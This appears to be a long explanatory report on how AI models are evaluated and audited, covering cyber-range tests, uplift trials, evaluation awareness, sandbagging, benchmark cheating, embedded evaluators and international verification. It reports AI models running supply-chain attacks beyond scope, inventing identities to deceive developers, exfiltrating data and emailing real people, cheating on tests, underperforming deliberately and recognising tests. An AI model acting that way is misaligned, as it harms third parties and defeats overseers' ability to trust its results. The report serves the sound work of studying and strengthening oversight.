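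METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Scoring it as success raised the figure above 270 hours, far beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work because the exclusion left several of the longest tasks with no data, and so very little to limit the top of the estimate.

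METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

How to score cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company that wants to sell Sol for programming work should count a stolen answer as a failure, because its customers' problems don't come with hidden answers. That rule is less suitable for assessing hacking risk, because a model that finds a hole in its test environment has shown a skill that a hacker would want, even though it failed the programming task.

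A more recent capability test had a much clearer result. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

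The models started with network access but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. AISI had planted a route for models to find in earlier tests, but did not do so in this one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

These successes are hard to attribute to luck, but the network was easier to attack than AISI had intended because a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network also had automated protection but no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating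 the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

A failed attempt is weaker evidence. Sol might have got further with more computing time or better supporting software. AISI has found that raising the usual cap on computing changes how capable an agent appears and how fast the field seems to be advancing. In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reported that the model had solved none of the company's hardest challenges. That result is compatible with the later break-ins, because the targets were different, but anyone who took it as the limit of Astra's abilities would have been surprised in December.

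### Tests of tendency

AISI's September study of Astra tested what the model would do when it had a chance to overstep its instructions. The researchers gave it security work inside a simulated internet and watched for attacks on software outside the scope of the job. They looked particularly for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will use.

GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. During its attacks, Astra invented identities to deceive developers. AISI had turned off OpenAI's filters for blocking hacking, so the figures describe the underlying model, not the product customers get.

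Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The reply was arguably ambiguous, so AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks, so ambiguity can't fully explain its behaviour. However, the 29.2% figure does not measure how often it breaks an explicit ban.

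OpenAI concluded from its own evaluations that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that one of OpenAI's simulations produced 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra took a service's login credential and used it to read private messages.

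The gap between 29.2% and roughly 0.06% comes mostly from the choice of situations. AISI drew on earlier incidents to build scenarios where trouble was likely, whereas OpenAI's simulation covered tens of thousands of tasks. A model can behave better than its predecessor in most jobs and much worse in one kind of security job. OpenAI's number is more relevant to a company that wants an office assistant, and AISI's to one that plans to have Astra do security testing.

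Neither number can be turned into a general probability that Astra is dangerous. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model and its safety tests. Six days after publishing it, OpenAI added a similar caution that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Trials of how much AI helps people do harm

Misuse involves a person as well as a model, so a model might answer exam questions about viruses better than an expert and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. An uplift trial directly measures how much AI helps by comparing people who have it with similar people who don't.

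*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind on hands-on laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use.

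Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because only nine people succeeded in total, these results give little indication of whether AI helped or hindered. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by about three quarters.

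The rest of the data showed signs of a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, the AI group was also more likely to reach that step. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

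The participants' experience suggests why the effect was small. The models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because it is easier to copy a hand movement from a video than from written instructions.

The trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not multiply a novice's chances tenfold, but it can't show that they gave no help. It also has little bearing on trained biologists, who may know which questions to ask and notice when an answer is wrong. The results don't apply directly to newer models either. The work ended in August 2025 and the results came out the following February, a long delay when AI companies release new models every few months.

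This trial and the Zero Energy test also support opposite conclusions about benchmarks. In biology, the models were less useful to novices than their high scores on written tests suggested. Hacking takes place entirely on a computer, so an agent that succeeds in a simulation would not need a person to carry out the attack elsewhere. Evidence that benchmarks exaggerate danger in biology is therefore no reason to assume that they also exaggerate it in hacking.

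### Monitoring after release

No laboratory can anticipate everything users will ask of a system or every network it will connect to. Monitoring after release collects evidence from real use. It can show that a harm has happened. With a record of how often people used the system, it can also show how common the harm is.

The number of uses is hard to know because companies hold most of the logs, but outsiders can gather some background information. To learn what tasks AI agents perform, for instance, AISI has analysed 177,000 tools that people built for them. This can indicate where agents could do damage, but it doesn't measure how much damage they have done.

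The AISI incident in which Anthropic's Mythos posed as real people gives an idea of what live monitoring can catch, although the agents were being tested, not used by customers. AISI had given several models the same security problem, in 122 runs. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving the test environment on the morning of 28 July 2026 through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then reviewed the agents' activity and found irregularities in 10 runs, going back to 25 July.

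Safety testers counted 19 attempts by AI models to compromise real people and organisations, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 made 17 of the attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol made the other two. The attempts included deceptive emails.

A network alarm revealed this behavior, which the score on the security problem would not have shown. That is a good reason to monitor what a system does as well as grade its answers. But the alarm came up to three days after the first incident, when the agents had already contacted strangers. Monitoring can limit this kind of harm, but usually only after someone has been harmed.

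### What a clean record leaves open

A system that completes 300 test runs without failing could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%.

If each run has the same chance of failure, *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

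For 300 clean runs, the bound is 3/300, or 1%, which would allow up to 10,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need 3 million clean runs. At $168 each, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's simulated network, those runs would cost about $500 million.

A failure rate of one in a million may still be too high. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, so a failure that affected one user in a million each week would occur about 1,000 times a week. Whether that is tolerable depends on how serious the failure is, which could range from a rude answer to help with a weapon.

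A criminal can also keep trying. If a safeguard fails 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

The same bound applies to GPT-5.5, which carried out no attacks in AISI's September study. It had a smaller set of tests than the other models, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. As an illustration, if the set had contained 48 runs, the bound would have been about 6%, practically the same as Sol's measured rate. Readers therefore need to know the number of runs before they rank the two models.

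The formula works for a perfect record of successes too. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 break-ins out of 12 look like certainty, but they are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. (For so few runs it is better to solve the equation exactly, since 3/*n* gives a slightly lower figure.)

Real tests are often less informative than the formula suggests, because it assumes that every failure gets noticed. If a monitor catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the system's future use. Running one scenario 300 times measures the failure rate in that scenario precisely but reveals very little about scenarios nobody thought of. The 19 attempts in July were not independent. AISI's researchers traced them to "a few connected behaviors", so they amount to far fewer than 19 separate pieces of evidence.

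### When a system recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a system behaves well only when it recognises a test, passing is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The example below, which uses invented numbers, shows how much weaker.

If 100 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous, a system chosen at random has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing. A test that passes 99% of safe systems and 20% of dangerous ones would pass 891 of the 900 safe systems and 20 of the 100 dangerous ones. Of the 911 that pass, 20 would be dangerous. The test would be useful because a pass lowers the chance that a system is dangerous from 10% to about 2.2%.

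Now suppose that a dangerous system recognises the test 80% of the time, and always passes when it does. Of the 100 dangerous systems, 80 recognise the test and pass. The other 20 don't recognise it, but 20% of them, or four, pass anyway. So 84 of the 975 systems that pass are dangerous. A pass now lowers the chance that a system is dangerous only from 10% to about 8.6%, which makes it much less reassuring than before.

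Repeating the test may not help. If the same 80 systems recognise it every time, a second pass brings the chance down only to about 8.4%. If none recognised it, two independent passes would bring the chance below 0.5%.

A failure is still informative, however. When systems can recognize the test, 16 dangerous systems and 9 safe ones fail, so a system that fails has a 64% chance of being dangerous. This kind of evaluation awareness mostly weakens the evidence from a pass, so investigators should hesitate to dismiss a failure because the model may have noticed the test.

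There is an exception when a model thinks nothing real is at stake. AISI named the model's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra study, and this could have pushed the result either way. Astra might have attacked more freely because it thought the targets were fake. Eastern Eye reports that Astra sometimes went ahead after reasoning that an action was harmless. But after reading the records and comparing them with earlier incidents, AISI thought the model could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

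*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can recognize a test when asked to. It used 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time. People scored 0.92. Both Gemini and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

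A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined whether this recognition affects behaviour. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Increasing this reasoning reduced covert actions, and decreasing it raised them. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the model thought it was being tested.

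Work from 2026 gives little reason to think the problem is shrinking. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. In April, AISI tested an agent called OpenClaw in a closed-off environment and found that it could identify the institute by name and infer the identity of one of its human operators. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results that favour their continued operation.

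None of these measurements can replace the invented 80%, because that would require knowing how often dangerous systems recognise a particular test and hide their behaviour in response. Researchers don't have a collection of known dangerous systems to try the test on. The calculation therefore shows only how informative a pass would be under different assumptions.

Because a model may recognise that it is being tested, the best available response is to make tests harder to tell apart from real work, for example by building them from records of real use, and then to compare the results with monitoring data collected after release. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can also try to suppress its awareness of the test and see whether its behaviour changes.

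METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also detect worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. This argument is sound but needs a limit, because if good and bad behaviour are both warnings, no test could ever count in a model's favour. A developer can avoid this problem only with evidence about why the behaviour improved, which requires much deeper access than an ordinary pre-release test.

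### Deliberate underperformance

A system that recognises a capability test might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that hides its hacking skill could score below the capability threshold for tighter controls.

AISI tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in a game between two teams, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues, 2025). One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and the other team could not reliably identify which ones. Tests based only on the models' answers failed because a sandbagging model can imitate a weaker one.

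Further training worked better. Training the sandbagging models on a single correct demonstration of a task restored their hidden ability. The same training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been. But a government that wants to know the most a model can do doesn't need to prove sandbagging. It can train the model briefly on the task and use the higher score.

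### Leaked answers and tests that are too easy

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. If its answers get into a model's training data, the benchmark is contaminated, and a high score may reflect memory more than ability. An agent with internet access can also inflate its score by looking up a published solution during the test.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows how far cheating can inflate a score. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 tasks from a hacking benchmark and audited every run. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. When he forbade cheating and warned that it would mean automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after receiving anti-cheating instructions.

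An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark. Newer models may cheat more, but Kouremetis also looked much harder. His employer, Dreadnode, is a security company with a commercial reason to publicise the problem. AISI, which has no such interest, also found cheating in every model it checked. Five leading models had 475 runs each and cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of them, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not cheat more often, so AISI suspects that training methods matter more than ability.

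The best protection against contamination is to use new tasks that have never been online and to read carefully what the model did to get its answer. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI combines human review with a second AI model that looks for cheating. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the second model may miss some cases.

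Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models score close to the highest result seen so far and the differences between them are too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks it examined were saturated.

That share depends a lot on how one measures chance. A test with more questions can normally detect smaller differences, but Akhtar and colleagues deliberately reduced this effect so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate. If the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 92%, their standard formula treats the test as if it had 20 questions and gives a saturation score of 0.86 out of 1, which they class as high. Counting all 400 questions would give a score of about 0.05, which they class as low.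 When they checked the effect of this choice, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% stayed in the same class. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

It also found that benchmarks written by experts lasted longer, while keeping the questions private made no clear difference. The second result is weak because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Private questions are still worth having because they protect against contamination, a separate problem.

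Saturation matters most when assessors want to compare models or see how fast they are improving. If every leading model gets top marks on a valid test of a dangerous skill, the test still shows that they all have it. To learn how much more the models can do, assessors need harder tasks, which take time to make. AISI's hardest network took five months to build, and two models solved it in every run they finished.

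### A model without its tools and setting

Most of the results above describe a model under laboratory conditions, but people use it in a particular workplace, as part of a product with safeguards and tools. A model tested with its safeguards off may look more dangerous than the product customers can buy, while one tested with limited computing power and basic tools may look less dangerous than the agent a skilled attacker could build from it.

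Test results also depend on whether anyone is defending the network. After testing an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, AISI warned that its simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy added stronger protection but still had nobody on duty to respond when something looked wrong.

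Assessors can deal with part of this by testing a system in more than one form. Testing the bare model with good tools and a large budget shows what could happen if someone gets around the safeguards, while testing the finished product shows what the safeguards achieve. The UK government has also tried frontier models in its own cyber defence work, reasoning that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real use.

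Field trials are slow, and a result from one workplace may not carry over to another, but they are the closest match to the decision most users face. A hospital considering an AI agent needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes with the hospital's own records and staff, and whether someone catches those mistakes before they reach a patient.

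## How outside bodies could obtain evidence they can check

AI developers design most of the safety tests for their own models and choose which results to share with governments. Medicines and aircraft, by contrast, go through standard assessments by independent parties. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that without similar assessments for AI, confidence in a model's safety largely depends on the developer's goodwill. Outsiders need access to the model, and sometimes to the company, to check a developer's claims.

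### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between evaluators who can only send a model questions, those who can see inside it, and those who can also examine how the company built it. The table divides these levels of access slightly more finely.

| What the evaluator gets | What it can establish | What stays unknown |
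|---|---|---|
| Queries: sending inputs and reading outputs | That the model does something, and how often under these conditions | Why it does it, and what an untried input would produce |
| Activations: the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer | Whether they contain signs of dishonesty or of recognising a test | How the model came to be that way |
| Weights: the numbers fixed by training, with permission to change them | What the model can do after further training or without its safeguards | What the developer rewarded during training |
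| Training data, code and records | Whether training encouraged a bad behaviour, or included the test answers | How the company uses the model |
| Staff, logs and internal systems | What went wrong inside the company and how people responded | Anything that nobody recorded or mentions |

An evaluator needs, at a minimum, to be able to query the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that queries give concrete evidence about a specific system, work on any design, and let an auditor test a situation before it arises in real life. The paper's claim that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice is too strong, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

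An evaluator who can only query the model must also guess which inputs will cause trouble. As Casper and colleagues explain, an evaluator with the weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a harmful answer. An evaluator with the weights can also train the model a little further. If the model refuses to discuss explosives, for example, a short round of training may remove the refusal and reveal how much information about them it can provide.

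Researchers with access to a model's activations can also train a second program to predict from them whether the model is being honest. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that, for a closed model, outsiders can assess such a detector only if the developer gives them deeper access.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* listed Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai as publishing the weights of frontier models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba had published weights only for less capable models. Published weights let any government run its own tests, but they don't include the training data or the company's records.

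Suppose an agent attacks a stranger's server during training. Investigators can query the agent to learn whether it will do so again, and its activations may indicate whether it knew the server was real. But they need the training records to learn whether the agent earned a reward for the attack, and they can learn how long it took anyone to notice only from logs and staff.

Developers worry that deeper access will lead to theft. The worry is reasonable, since attackers also target evaluators. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to reach public models, and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got no sensitive information. Casper and colleagues suggest that evaluators could run their analyses through a controlled interface, or in a secure room at the company, without holding the model files.

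### Joint tests by national institutes

The network of national AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

That same month, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led its first joint exercise, which tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The tests covered academic knowledge, several languages, and whether the model made things up when answering from a text. The exercise was a pilot, intended largely to find out whether different institutes could run the same test in the same way.

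Singapore led the second exercise in early 2025, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The institutes tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. They checked whether the models would help with crimes, reveal private information, infringe copyright or drop their safeguards. The effectiveness of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm.

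The institutes had both an AI model and human reviewers grade the answers, and found that the AI model's grades varied in reliability. A country that relies on automated grading in its own language may therefore get a wrong result even if the test is good.

The same participants ran a third exercise on AI agents in 2025. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on hacking. The institutes said they were mainly interested in how to run such tests, not in how the models scored.

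These exercises provide little evidence about whether any frontier model is dangerous. The first two used models that anyone could download, so the institutes did not need special access. The published lists of participants in the second and third do not include the United States, where companies build most of the leading models. The American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024, but only because the companies let them.

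### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. At the end of the month, both companies signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord did not explain how such reviews should work.

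AI companies had already given outsiders deep access in a few cases. In 2024 Anthropic gave employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models, along with the models' unedited written reasoning and confidential information about how staff used and monitored AI.

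Anthropic has gone furthest in carrying out the September promise. The company announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction.

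Other evaluators get much less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. At its level of access, SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

OpenAI signed agreements in November with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators can use some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and versions of models saved during training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He seems to be right, since OpenAI decides what to provide based on what it thinks each evaluation needs.

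Six people from Apollo are to spend four months checking four claims, including that training did not reward OpenAI's models for secretly working against the company. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo would need a log or OpenAI's confirmation to publish this. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

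The companies and evaluators disagreed about these terms. On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. More than 200 researchers signed a letter demanding that evaluators control their own findings and have protection from retaliation.

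The cost of redaction is clearest in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This 11-week inquiry began before the September promise and was separate from it. METR concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Scores on Anthropic's version of a general index of AI ability had grown at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

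Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it described the important redactions as far as it could. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot check whether METR chose the right one. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drove the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

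McCandlish has a good argument, but it also protects Anthropic's commercial position. A second evaluator with the same access could at least say whether it reached the same conclusion. If the two evaluators worked separately and agreed, the UN panel could rely on their confidential reviews more safely than on a single one.

Money can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that its first choice of evaluator was the consulting company Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company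 with which they have other significant business. This rule is sensible because an evaluator who finds a serious problem shouldn't have to worry about losing an unrelated contract.

Even an honest evaluator with complete access needs claims that can be checked. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make structured safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Apollo's four claims are a step toward checkable claims, because a single internal log could refute one of them.

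### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including American and Chinese ones that companies offer in the EU, so it doesn't have to rely on a company's invitation.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from the company. If these are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through queries or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw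 the model.

These powers are much stronger than any UN body has over AI. But the Act doesn't list surprise visits to a developer's offices among them, so the Commission mostly has to know what to ask for. The powers also concern models on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a company only uses internally. METR found, for example, that the models speeding up Anthropic's research were unreleased.

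The Act also protects trade secrets, so the Commission may be unable to publish much of what it learns. A government in Africa or Asia could learn that the Commission had ordered changes to a model but not see the test behind the order. It would still know more than if the company had tested the model privately and said nothing.

### How rival states could check each other's claims

If the United States and China agreed not to train any model above a certain size until both had tested it, each would want proof that the other was complying. But neither would let the other's inspectors copy its best model. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's report would apply much more strongly between two rival militaries.

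Most proposals start with computing chips, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of them and few companies can make them. A single supplier has at least 80% of the world market at several steps of the supply chain, according to the Panel. States could therefore keep a register of chips from the factory onwards. They can already find the largest data centres from satellite images and electricity use, but satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

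In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether a developer had trained the model it declared. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would later give inspectors a record of the whole training run. The inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen pieces of the run and compare the results with the snapshots, which wouldn't match if the developer had trained a different model. The inspectors would work in a facility that both sides trusted, so that the model never left it. No two countries have built such a system.

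Some of the necessary technology is already on sale. Recent Nvidia chips can produce a signed statement about the software they are running, a process called attestation, and in late 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software that can estimate which country a chip is in. But a state that wants to cheat has physical access to the chips in its own buildings. In October 2025 university researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device that costs less than $1,000 reads secrets from a server's memory and lets an attacker forge attestations. Chips would need much better protection against tampering before a rival government could trust their attestations.

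Inspectors also need to know whether the model in use is the one they tested. A developer can compute a hash, a short code that changes if even one weight changes, and give it to the inspectors without revealing the model. A trusted device could later confirm that the running model has the same hash. But every routine update would also change the hash, so inspectors would have to decide which updates require new tests.

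Inspectors who can only query a model can compare its answers statistically with those of a reference copy. Irena Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models this way in 2024, and found that 11 answered differently from the published weights. The method works today, but it requires a reference copy, which a rival state won't want to hand over.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem by showing mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights. In 2024 a system called zkLLM produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) in just under 15 minutes. That is too slow for every piece of text a chatbot produces, and frontier models are much bigger.

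In a 2025 report on verifying international AI agreements, Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features in chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. They think the layers could eventually work together, but note that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies. For now, a state could probably confirm that a rival has a huge data centre, but it couldn't rule out that someone there had trained a forbidden model.

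### Nuclear and chemical inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. States declare what they have, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, so it knows how large a discrepancy to look for.

This system depends on states declaring everything. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the declared material at Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear centre while Iraq did secret weapons work in other buildings there. In response, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997. In states that accept it, inspectors have wider access and can take environmental samples.

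An inspector who accounts for every chip in a data centre still can't say how many copies of a trained model exist. Chips, like nuclear material, are physical, expensive and hard to make, but a trained model can be copied, unlike 8 kilograms of plutonium. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Someone who steals it needs far fewer chips to run it than the developer needed to train it.

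The chemical weapons treaty is a closer match in another respect, because it covers private factories with legitimate trade secrets. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can set their analysis equipment to show only matches with a list of relevant chemicals, so they don't learn what else a company makes. When samples leave the site, at least two approved laboratories analyse them separately. Similarly, two institutes could test an AI model separately and each report only whether it crossed an agreed capability threshold.

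A chemical can leave traces in soil for years, whereas a developer can delete a log or retrain a model the day after inspectors leave. A list of dangerous AI abilities would also need constant revision, unlike the fairly stable list of chemicals. The previous section's results show how hard these abilities are to measure.

The treaty also allows a challenge inspection, in which one state can demand a visit to any site in another at short notice and the other state cannot refuse. By 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect, no state had requested one. Governments may fear a retaliatory request or the embarrassment of finding nothing. The same right in an AI treaty could produce equally little evidence.

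### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and sent inspectors back with the right to go anywhere. Hans Blix led the search for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and the IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for a nuclear programme. On 5 February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the Council that Iraq was hiding weapons and trying to build a nuclear bomb. He played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs.

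One of Powell's main claims was about aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. He acknowledged that experts disagreed about them, but said most American experts thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The IAEA visited the sites, interviewed Iraqi staff, and studied the designs and purchase records. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets.

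Another claim, which President George W. Bush had made in January, was that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa. Some of the evidence consisted of letters about a deal with Niger. The IAEA got copies in February and quickly concluded that they were fake. One letter dated 2000 carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989.

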